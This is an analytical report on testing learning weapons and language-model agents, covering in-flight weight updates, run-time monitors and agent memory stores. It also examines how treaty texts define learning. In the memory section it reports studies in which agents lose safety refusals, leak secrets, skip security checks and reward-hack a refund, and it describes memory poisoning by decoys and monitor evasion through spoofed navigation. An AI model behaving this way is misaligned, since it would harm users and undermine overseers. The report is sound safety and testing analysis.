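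Units also diverge. Suppose two interceptors start with identical weights and keep their updated weights between flights. One repeatedly films the helicopter that scores 0.73 and ends up classifying everything as a drone, while the other films the one that scores 0.55 and ends up rejecting everything. Testing a random sample of ten from a fleet of 100 such interceptors provides some evidence about average performance that day but little about the worst unit, and the results go out of date as the fleet keeps flying.

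Federated learning is one way to keep units similar. Each unit sends its weight changes, rather than its video, to a central computer, which combines them and sends back a shared model. Units then diverge only between exchanges, but a bad update can reach all of them. Differences between units also have some military value, because an enemy who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it in every identical copy. Feldman and colleagues recommend diverse models for this reason, but they want developers to build and regularly revisit them, which is safer than relying on whatever differences arise during missions. They also warn that more adaptable classifiers are easier to manipulate.

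After an accident, investigators need the weights the interceptor had when it happened. Feldman and colleagues call for weapons to record their inputs in a form that investigators can trace to actions. If the weights change in flight, investigators also need the starting weights, every training image in the right order, how the images were divided into batches, and any random numbers used. They must then reproduce the onboard computer's arithmetic closely, because small rounding differences can grow over thousands of updates.

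The interceptor could save its weights instead. A network with 25 million parameters takes up 100 megabytes at four bytes each, so saving it ten times a second during a 20-second pursuit would take 20 gigabytes. Saving only the parameters that Tent trains would take less than 200 megabytes. If the interceptor will explode, it has to send this log before impact, possibly over a jammed radio link.

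Resetting the weights before every launch solves much of the problem, as it does for an adaptive autopilot, because every unit then starts with the same weights and each test flight contains a complete learning history. Testers still cannot say much about how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, which are the main reason for learning in flight, and investigators still need the log.

### A run-time monitor with a fallback

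The main reply to these difficulties is that testers do not have to predict everything a learning network will do if other software limits the consequences. A run-time monitor for the interceptor might work as follows:

1. The learning network proposes a manoeuvre.
2. The monitor, whose code and settings stay fixed, reads the interceptor's position, speed and altitude from sensors that do not depend on the network.
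3. It calculates whether the interceptor could still stay within its limits if a fallback controller took over after the manoeuvre.
4. If so, the manoeuvre goes ahead. If not, the monitor blocks it and the fallback, a fixed controller that testers have already accepted, turns the interceptor away or lands it.
5. The monitor records the event and returns control to the network only when a preset condition holds, such as a safe distance from the boundary.

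The calculation in step 3 has to allow for the time and space that the fallback needs. Suppose the interceptor is flying at 60 metres per second straight towards closed airspace, and the fallback can turn it with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. The radius of the turn is 60²/20, or 180 metres. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 6 metres and error in the measured position adds 10 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 196 metres from the boundary.

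The frozen-model assumption can hold for the monitor and the fallback even while the camera model changes, so tests showing that they keep the interceptor out of closed airspace remain useful after every weight update. The monitor and the fallback still depend on accurate sensors, and an enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could defeat a monitor that relies on those signals.

The monitor can check speed, area and altitude because sensors measure them directly and designers can set limits in advance, but checking whether the target is really an attack drone would require another means of identification. If a more reliable one existed, designers would want to use it for the original identification. A monitor could block attacks on anything that broadcasts a friendly identification signal or flies faster than any known drone, but it would still allow an attack on a helicopter flying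 at a drone's speed with its transmitter off.

Designers could also keep a frozen copy of the accepted camera model and allow an attack only if both that copy and the learning model identify a drone. The interceptor would then never attack an object that the accepted version would have rejected on the same images. Updates could still steer the interceptor to viewpoints from which the accepted version makes mistakes. More importantly, the interceptor could not attack a new jet drone that the accepted version does not recognise, however well the learning model has adapted, so preserving the old test evidence this way gives up much of the benefit of learning.

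A weaker option is to raise an alarm when the two models often disagree. Lim and colleagues calculate the disagreement rate for every batch, but they treat a high rate as a sign that conditions have moved away from the original training data. In such conditions the frozen model may be the one that is wrong, so the alarm would go off when adaptation is most useful as well as when it has failed.

### Evidence of use in fielded weapons

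Neural networks on NASA's modified F-15 changed their 23 weights in flight, but the plane was a research aircraft with a pilot on board. Public evidence about weapons consists mostly of experiments, plans and manufacturers' claims.

In an undated article in the trade publication Janes, Justin Neroda, a vice president at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, called training algorithms at the tactical edge (on or near the front line) "relatively non-existent" in current systems, but expected it to become more common. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by July 2026 militaries were increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones.

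The best official example is an experiment that involved retraining models rather than drones learning in flight. *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) reports that soldiers, scientists and engineers from Australia, Britain and the United States spent three weeks testing uncrewed systems together. One of the Australian scientists described retraining models in the field and rapidly exchanging them. This could make updates much faster, but people can still test a new model before a drone uses it.

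The Swedish company Scaleout sells a ground system that collects images, supports labelling, trains models and deploys them without a cloud connection. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) states that the company has tested the system in live exercises with real drone video. Because the process includes labelling, this also looks like retraining between missions. Elsewhere, Scaleout describes updating models directly on drones, operators' tablets or command posts and sharing only the updates. A drone that used its new weights immediately would be learning during the mission, but Scaleout describes this as a capability and does not document a deployment.

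Headlines can make such plans sound more advanced than they are. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* is about a partnership between Scaleout and AI Verse, a French maker of synthetic training data. The two firms aim to train and continuously improve counter-drone models in the field, a much weaker claim than the headline's.

Limited computing power may be one reason for caution. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* notes that where an enemy can jam communications, models have to be small enough to run on the drone and fast enough for combat. Training takes memory and time that recognition also needs. But Tent needs only one gradient calculation per image, and the method in *CTTA-T* added less than 35 percent to processing time. The lack of right answers to train on will probably remain a problem even when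 onboard computers are fast enough.

None of these accounts documents a fielded weapon that updates its own network's weights in use. Such a weapon could still exist, since armed forces have good reasons to keep the feature secret. A drone's owner can check whether its weights changed in flight by comparing their digital fingerprint before take-off with the fingerprint after landing, before any reset.

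## Context and memory in language-model agents

Training a network in flight changes the digital fingerprint of its weights file. A language-model agent can start giving different advice while that fingerprint stays the same, because its output also depends on its input text, some of which the agent may have written itself.

### How a saved note returns to the input

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If the planning agent on the ground seems to remember last night's raid, the software around the model has put a record of it back into the input. A typical cycle has six steps:

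1. The software assembles an input from the agent's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new radar summary and any saved notes that seem relevant.
2. The model produces text. Some of it is a recommendation for the crew, and some may be a command to a tool, such as a database search.
3. The software runs the command and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there.
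4. After the raid, crews report what happened.
5. The model writes a short note about the raid, and the software saves it in the memory store.
6. Days later, another radar summary arrives, the software searches the store, and the note goes back into the input.

The search in the last step determines which notes have any effect. One common method, BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Another represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the lists. Since the software usually passes only the top few results to the model, a stored note can go unused for weeks until a report matches it.

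Designers can restrict when an agent writes to its memory. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that can search its memory at any point in a task but can save notes only after the task, once it has received feedback. This keeps it from storing a confident mistake partway through.

### One note, same weights

Suppose on Monday radar and spotters report eight drones approaching, four of them white. The planning agent recommends eight interceptors. On Tuesday three white drones come down without warheads, and a crew reports them as decoys. The agent saves a note: "White drones are decoys. Keep interceptors for the others."

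The following Monday, a tester replays the first report. The search finds the note because both texts mention white drones, and the agent now recommends four interceptors. To allow for randomness, the tester runs the report 20 times with each version of the memory store:

| Memory store | Recommends eight | Recommends four |
|---|---|---|
| First Monday's | 19 | 1 |
| Second Monday's | 2 | 18 |
| Second Monday's, with the note deleted | 19 | 1 |

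The last row shows that the note caused the change. In the notation y = f(x; w, a, m), only m differs. The weights file has the same fingerprint as it did a week earlier, and nobody has edited the instructions or the software.

The crew reported on three drones on one night, but the note states a rule about all white drones. If the enemy then arms its white drones, the agent will recommend half the interceptors the city needs. An enemy who guessed how the agent worked could cause this deliberately by sending cheap white decoys for a few nights, without touching the agent's computer. The crew still approves each launch, but to catch the error it would have to notice that four recommendations were missing.

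### Sessions, shared stores and rewritten instructions

If the software starts every raid with an empty conversation and the agent has no memory store, reports from one raid cannot affect the agent's advice in the next. The context can still change a great deal within a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software often replaces older messages with a summary. Tablan and colleagues cite research in which such compression lost 60 percent of the stored facts and removed constraints on the agent's behaviour without notice. An order not to intercept drones above a hospital could disappear from the planning agent's input this way during the night.

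A memory store carries notes, including mistaken ones, from one session to the next. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that such memories can become "silently authoritative", meaning an agent reuses a passing remark as if it were established knowledge.

When agents share a store, a mistake can also spread between places. One crew's report about white drones could change the advice in every city by the next morning. Tablan and colleagues designed their system for this kind of sharing, including between different models. In their tests, the French model Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when it could read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's was 7 points higher with Mistral's notes. The paper also cites research in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with no memory. Replacing an agent's model therefore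 doesn't necessarily remove the influence of its old notes.

Some agents rewrite their own instructions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises both an agent's context and the skills the agent uses to build it. In such a system the procedure for updating m changes with use, so a tester's approval of the original procedure does not cover later versions.

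Agents can also write small programs and save them as tools. The planning agent might write one that converts radar altitudes from feet to metres, and later apply it to a radar that already reports metres. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight language models. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to create a tool, and the second called for a similar tool where security mattered. On average, the agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely, sometimes because the tool had a flaw and sometimes because the agent skipped a check when using a sound tool.

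### The dispute over in-context learning

Researchers usually call a model's use of examples in its input "in-context learning", although the weights stay fixed. They disagree about whether the model is learning in any deeper sense.

One argument that it is learning rests on the mathematics of attention, the step in which a transformer (the usual design for language models) combines information from different parts of its input. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the answer to 3. An ordinary training program could fit the rule "answer = v · x" by gradient descent, starting from v = 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope at v = 0 is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. A step with learning rate 0.2 makes v equal to 2, and the answer for 3 is 6. For any set of examples x_i with answers y_i, one step from zero gives

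answer = v · x = η · Σ y_i · (x_i · x)

The expression on the right doesn't contain v. It multiplies each example's answer by a measure of how well that example matches the question, and adds up the results. Here that is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is again 6. A simplified attention layer calculates a sum of this form, so it can give the answer that a step of training would have given, while its stored weights stay the same.

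Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, found strong evidence that small transformers trained on simple regression tasks (fitting a curve to numbers) learn to perform gradient descent, and that deeper ones perform an accelerated version of it.

Critics doubt that transformers generally learn in context by gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training may never produce the weights a transformer would need to run a given algorithm, even if such weights exist. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead implement a second-order method, which also takes account of how the slope changes and typically needs fewer steps. These results concern regression and may not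 hold for large models trained on text. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) also re-examines the comparison.

The broad, functional definition of learning depends on how a system's responses change, not on what happens inside the network. By that definition, the planning agent learned between the two Mondays, whether or not its attention layers work like gradient descent. If the software had cleared everything after each raid, nothing would have lasted beyond it, even if the gradient-descent account were correct.

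Testers can apply this definition without access to the model's internals. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) introduces a method that controls the sequence of inputs to an agent and observes its behaviour, arguing that accuracy alone can hide important differences. For example, two agents might score the same although one discards old facts too readily and the other keeps them too long.

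Suppose the planning agent reads a weather database and changes its advice because the forecast has changed. Under the functional definition, whether it has learned depends on whether the database is part of the system or part of its surroundings. For testing, it makes sense to decide this by who writes the data. Data from a weather service is input, like data from radar, while notes that the agent writes for its own later use are part of the system.

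### Gains from edited context

Changing only the input can improve an agent a great deal. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a method that keeps a list of short lessons in the agent's input. The same model attempts each task, reviews the attempt and proposes new lessons, which ordinary software merges into the list.

They tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks involving email, files and other everyday apps. An agent built on the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 percent without the lessons. It averaged 56.1 percent when it updated its list after every task, and 59.5 percent when it also began with lessons from separate training tasks. It made these gains without seeing correct answers, relying on signals such as whether its code had run.

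ACE can reduce accuracy when such signals are missing. In a test of labelling terms in financial documents, it raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when it received the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3 percent when it didn't. In a second financial test, it helped either way. An air-defence agent would get some feedback, since a drone hitting the city would be noticed, but that feedback would rarely show what would have happened if the agent had recommended a different launch.

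Tablan and colleagues ran 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks four times each. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its baseline when the agent was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also saw the verified solution after each failure. When Claude Sonnet 5 was shown solutions in the same way, its success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the tasks repeat and an agent can succeed by recalling a solution it has already seen. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

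Memory can also help an agent follow its rules. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes an airline agent whose memory retrieved a policy clause in time to stop it from making a forbidden change to a ticket. A similar reminder could help an agent keep following the hospital order through a long night.

### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Notes can lose their value even when everything that went into them was correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it rewrite its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53 percent of the same 19 puzzles. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting.

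They also let agents built on four models inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four agents improved and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up performing better than it did without memory. A tester who examined them at their peak would have approved all four.

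The decline can also happen in a single step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that used an earlier method to rewrite its whole context after every task. At step 60, the context held 18,282 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and accuracy was 66.7 percent. One step later, the agent had condensed the context to 122 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved with no added context. ACE edits individual entries partly to avoid such a collapse.

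Keeping raw records of past episodes is another defence. In the experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, agents that could keep raw records were twice as accurate as agents forced to turn every episode into lessons. But raw records grow without limit, and for the planning agent they would eventually include every radar summary of the war.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines 355 failures on tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52 percent of them to a note the agent had followed. The note itself was wrong in 70 cases. In the other cases traced to a note, the agent applied a valid note where it didn't belong (41), misused it (45) or overlooked a better one (28). Deleting every wrong note would have addressed only about a fifth of the 355 failures.

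### Safety losses as memory grows

Experience with ordinary tasks can weaken an agent's safety training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through three rounds of software repair tasks and summarise the strategies it had used. Before these tasks, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

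In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversation and faced ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, but the result suggests that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to cause such a collapse.

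An agent may also do worse over time because its tasks become harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, saw this when they ran an email assistant on messages from Enron, a company then heading for collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory. To isolate the effect of memory, they saved a copy of the memory store after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. The store was read-only during the tests, so one test couldn't affect the next. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the agent replied safely without the store and the unsafe material could be traced to the store.

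Researchers tested eight memory designs on simulated records from a medical practice and a university, with about 4,000 harmless interactions in each. In designs that searched widely through old material, the rate of unsafe replies caused by memory typically rose as the store grew, reaching roughly 30 to 50 percent. A design that favoured recent material stayed at about 10 to 20 percent. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates do not estimate how often agents fail in practice. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but also rose.

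Al-Tawaha and colleagues then tested agents that can read files and run programs on a developer's computer. As the agents added routine notes to memory, they exposed passwords and similar secrets more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem.

None of these interactions involved an attacker. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) added misleading memories, unreliable tool results and biased feedback. They report that safety fell substantially and conclude that fixed warnings in the prompt are not an adequate defence.

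The experiments cover customer service, office work and coding, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a military planning agent would fail. But the experiments show that an agent can pass a safety test and later fail it with no change to its weights.

### Language-model agents in the US military

The clearest public evidence of military use comes from the United States. On 25 June 2026 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, announced Agent Network. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department is developing Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, and says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk, a trade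 publication, lists operational planning and predictive targeting among the agents' tasks. Whether such decision-support software needs a weapons review is a separate legal question.

Maven Smart System, which commanders use to manage targets and plan operations, includes generative AI among its basic functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel use the system as a whole. The Thunderforge programme supplies planning agents to the Pacific and European commands. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 percent faster in independent tests, but it is summarising coverage that promotes an e-book by the company Scale AI.

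GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose portal, had more than 2 million users in one week in September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It offers Google's Gemini and, since August, ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Some of this use is office work, such as drafting reports for Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Personnel have built more than half a million custom agents, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page that Google sponsored.

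*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command's agents practise in an isolated test environment before doing operational work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that people check the agents' work and retrain them before the next task. "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," he said. "Retrain" could mean changing an agent's weights, editing its instructions or adding notes, and each would need different tests. Loosening the agents' limits also matters to testers, because an agent with more permissions can do harm that it had no opportunity to do in earlier trials.

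It is unclear whether any of these military agents keeps memories between sessions. Neither the Agent Network announcement nor Lawrence's account of the cyber agents mentions a memory store. This is weak evidence that the agents have none, since announcements rarely go into such detail.

### What the accepted version has to include

For the planning agent, a fingerprint of the weights identifies only one part of the accepted version. Shao and colleagues list four parts of an agent that can evolve: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it carries out steps). A tester would need a somewhat longer list:

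| Component | How it might change | How to fix or record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its settings | A supplier replaces the model behind an online service | Fingerprint, or a contract for one fixed version |
| Instructions | A user or the agent edits them | Saved copy of the approved text |
| Memory store | The agent adds or rewrites a note | Read-only store or dated snapshots |
| Search index and settings | New notes push an old one out of the top results | Saved index, search software and number of results |
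| Tools | The agent writes a script, or a database changes format | Approved versions with fixed permissions |
| Surrounding software | Engineers change how it summarises long conversations | Version control |

The search index belongs on the list because adding harmless notes can change an agent's advice. Suppose the software gives the agent the three highest-ranked notes, and the third is "Some white drones are armed". If a new note about white drones ranks above it, the agent no longer receives the warning, although it remains in the store.

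Keeping such records is practical for one planning agent but much harder for half a million custom ones. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge, and adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual excludes generative AI, so it offers little help to testers of these agents.

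### Read-only memory, resets and snapshots

The simplest protection is to let the agent read its memory store but not write to it. If the software also clears the conversation after each raid, every raid starts from the accepted version, and test results still apply much as they do for a frozen network. But the agent then has no record of a new decoy from the night before.

People can reduce this drawback by reviewing proposed notes each morning and adding the good ones. This resembles retraining between missions, except that text changes instead of weights. Testers can compare the old and new note stores by replaying recorded reports, but randomness limits this comparison. If the agent gives a different recommendation in 4 percent of cases when testers run the same version twice, the measured disagreement rate d will be around 4 percent even if the new notes have no effect. The bound p_old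 + d then can't fall much below p_old plus 4 percentage points, unless testers hold the random choices fixed.

An agent's notes are easier to review than a model's weights because people can read them. A reviewer who compared the note "White drones are decoys" with the crew's report of three drones on one night would probably reject the note. But reading 10,000 notes at 15 seconds each would take about 42 hours, and a sensible note can still mislead the agent in a situation the reviewer did not foresee.

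Resetting the store at fixed intervals limits how long a bad note can last. A nightly reset would have removed the white-drone note before Wednesday, along with everything useful the agent had saved. Designers could instead give each note an expiry date, but a warning about a rare weapon might then expire before the weapon returns.

Memory snapshots let investigators reconstruct errors and crews go back to an earlier state, though they don't prevent errors. They take little storage: 10,000 notes of 1,000 characters each take up about 10 megabytes, a tenth of the space needed for the weights of a modest vision network. To reproduce a recommendation, investigators also need the exact model, instructions, index and tool results from that moment, so the memory alone will not be enough if the supplier has since withdrawn the model. A large archive of wartime notes would be valuable to an enemy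 who stole it.

Software can also check notes as the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines a request and the retrieved notes before the model replies. It caught 97 percent of the unsafe cases in the medical data and 98 percent in the university data. Its published scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical data and 60 percent in the university data. So many false alarms might be acceptable if each one only makes the agent answer without its notes, but they would burden a crew that had to investigate every alarm during a raid.

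### Testing across many possible memories

If the agent has to write to its own memory during operations, testers need evidence of how it will behave with memory contents it hasn't written yet. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of agent memory measure how well the memory works at a single point in time. A better test would generate many plausible histories, let the agent build a memory store from each, and examine its behaviour with every store.

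If a bad memory store would spoil every raid, each history counts as only one trial, as with a network that keeps training from flight to flight. Testers therefore need about 300 stores without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. If building each store takes 50 simulated ten-minute raids, building all 300 takes 2,500 hours on one computer, or 25 hours on 100 computers, before the final test.

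This is more feasible for the planning agent than for a camera model, because the agent reads text, which is easier to simulate convincingly than images of the sky. Testers can also follow Al-Tawaha and colleagues and examine each store at several points as it grows. Checking a store of 4,000 interactions every 200 interactions, with 40 requests each time, takes about 800 runs, plus matching runs without memory. Checks at fixed intervals can still miss a sudden change like the one after the refund, so testers might add a check whenever the agent saves a note that changes its answers to a few standard requests.

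Testers would also have to add campaigns in which an enemy tries to teach the agent false lessons, such as a week of white decoys followed by a night of armed white drones. They can't test every such campaign, and the agent's notes may make new ones possible.

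## How official texts define learning in use

A government that wants to restrict learning during operations or require extra tests for it must decide which changes count as learning. A rule about "machine learning" covers a camera model that trains in flight, but perhaps not a planning agent that saves notes. A rule about any change made without human approval covers both, along with an autopilot that corrects for wind. Governments and international bodies have chosen different wordings, and most of these wordings fit some of the four kinds of change much better than others.

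### The Geneva draft on mission parameters

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a Chair's draft dated 18 December, lists steps that states should take to keep these weapons under human judgement and control. One step is to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters cannot "significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The text gives "real-time machine learning" as an example of how that might happen.

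The draft does not define mission parameters, but the preceding step mentions the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, which is a reasonable guide. On that reading, the clause does not apply to retraining between missions, because people install the new weights, or to an autopilot's correction for wind, because the strength of that correction is not a mission parameter.

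Online weight updates are a harder case, even though the clause mentions machine learning by name. Suppose a crew orders an interceptor to hit attack drones within ten kilometres, and during the flight the camera model updates its weights and starts to classify helicopters as attack drones. The mission parameter is unchanged if it means the crew's order, but greatly modified if it means the set of objects the interceptor will now strike. The wording allows either reading, but the second fits the purpose of the clause better, since a limit on target types is useless if the weapon can redefine the types.

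The clause mentions machine learning only as an example, so other ways of changing the mission count too. If a planning agent's software summarises a long conversation and drops the order not to intercept drones above a hospital, the mission loses a geographical limit, even though no human decided to remove it and the weights did not change. The note that white drones are decoys is a less clear case. It halves the number of interceptors the agent recommends, but the crew still approves each launch, and the clause doesn't specify whether people must approve the change itself or only the resulting action.

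The word "significantly" creates another gap, because a system could change its parameters slightly on every flight without any single change being large enough to count. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at an online consultation in January raised concerns about this word. A few also wanted the text to require new training and technical support whenever developers modify an AI system, because such systems change continuously.

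### The clause from June to November 2026

The text went through four drafts and two sets of suggestions by the Chair before the final report, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Much of the dispute concerned human control in general. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in the March session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Some delegations argued that control was not a concept in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the safeguards should be judged by whether they could meet the challenges of this century. By the end of that week, more than 70 states supported negotiations based on the Chair's text, up from just over 40 at the start.

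The Chair issued a revised version on 5 June and included it in the draft final report in July. At the start of the last session, on 31 August, Brazil endorsed the June text on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, including France and Germany, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Brazil said the specific measures for putting human control into practice were crucial. The African Group also considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

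In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep four such measures, in paragraph 36(a) to (d), at their existing level of detail. The clause on mission parameters was probably one of them.

Little of the final bargaining is on the public record. On 3 September the Chair sent the paragraphs on human control to closed consultations, according to that day's United Nations transcript. A new draft had added the words "as feasible" to one of those paragraphs. Sri Lanka wanted the words deleted because they could turn a duty into a preference. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that states could now choose which measures to follow.

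A clause on mission parameters seems to have survived in the adopted report. Another United Nations transcript records that on 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said it did not read paragraph 36(d) as ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, including navigation and self-protection. Türkiye would have had little reason to say this unless 36(d) restricted changes to those parameters. Its statement did not mention machine learning, so it does not show whether the reference to machine learning also survived. Türkiye's reading would permit an autopilot to correct for wind. It might also permit a camera model to retrain itself in flight, provided the order to hit attack drones stayed the same.

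The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon affects how far the clause reaches. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL:Talk!, compares the final wording with earlier drafts, which required the weapon and its technological components to be "functionally integrated". The final report requires only that they operate together and can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without a human operator stepping in.

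Sari argues that the new wording could cover loosely connected parts of a network. An interceptor can fly without the planning agent, so the earlier wording would probably have excluded the agent. Under the new wording, the agent and its memory store might count as part of the weapon. The Chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

The Chair also recorded before adoption that a system remains covered if people specify only a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to engage. An interceptor sent to hunt "attack drones" is an example. Its weights determine which objects it classifies as attack drones, which is a good reason to count a change in the weights as a change in the mission.

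The group recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the elements, but endorsement alone would not have made them binding. At the conference in November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle its content or legal status. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

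The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia considered existing law fully applicable, saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye had also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Austria had warned that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disputes. The clause is therefore not binding, and any state can try to renegotiate its wording in the next round.

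### The Political Declaration and British policy

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. The declaration is not legally binding, but more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not deteriorated in "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI.

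"Self-learning" clearly covers online weight updates and arguably covers an agent that writes its own notes. "Continuously updating" is broader and could describe an autopilot that adjusts a parameter ten times a second, or a camera model that engineers retrain every night. The declaration covers most of the four kinds of change but requires little for each. Like the regression testing in US Directive 3000.09, the requirement protects only critical safety features, so it would not catch a camera model that learned to ignore jet drones. Monitoring also finds damage only after it has happened, which may be too late if the first sign of it is a strike on a helicopter.

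The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires AI systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits. People must review and test those limits regularly, particularly as systems "learn and evolve over time, or are deployed in new contexts". JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, sets out how its staff and suppliers should apply such principles throughout a system's life.

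This wording helps testers because it covers performance as a whole, not only safety features, and makes a changed environment a reason to test again even if the system has stayed the same. It would cover an agent whose notes make its advice worse, whether or not saving a note counts as learning. But "regularly" could mean every year or every flight. Monthly tests would suit a model that people retrain once a month, but an interceptor that updates its weights in flight could go through thousands of untested versions between them.

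### Chinese, French and German wordings

China set out five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, and in 2022 it used much the same list to describe the weapons it considers unacceptable. These weapons are lethal, they act without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, and they kill indiscriminately. The fifth characteristic, evolution, means that the weapon learns autonomously by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

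Under the Chinese definition, ordinary retraining is not evolution, because people carry it out. A wind correction that stays within fixed limits is not evolution either, because its designers expected it. A network that trains in flight might qualify, but only if it gained new capabilities. In the experiments with long image streams, networks mostly lost abilities they had started with. An interceptor that can no longer recognise helicopters has become more dangerous without expanding its functions. A planning agent comes closer to the definition when it writes itself a new software tool than when it saves a mistaken note about white drones.

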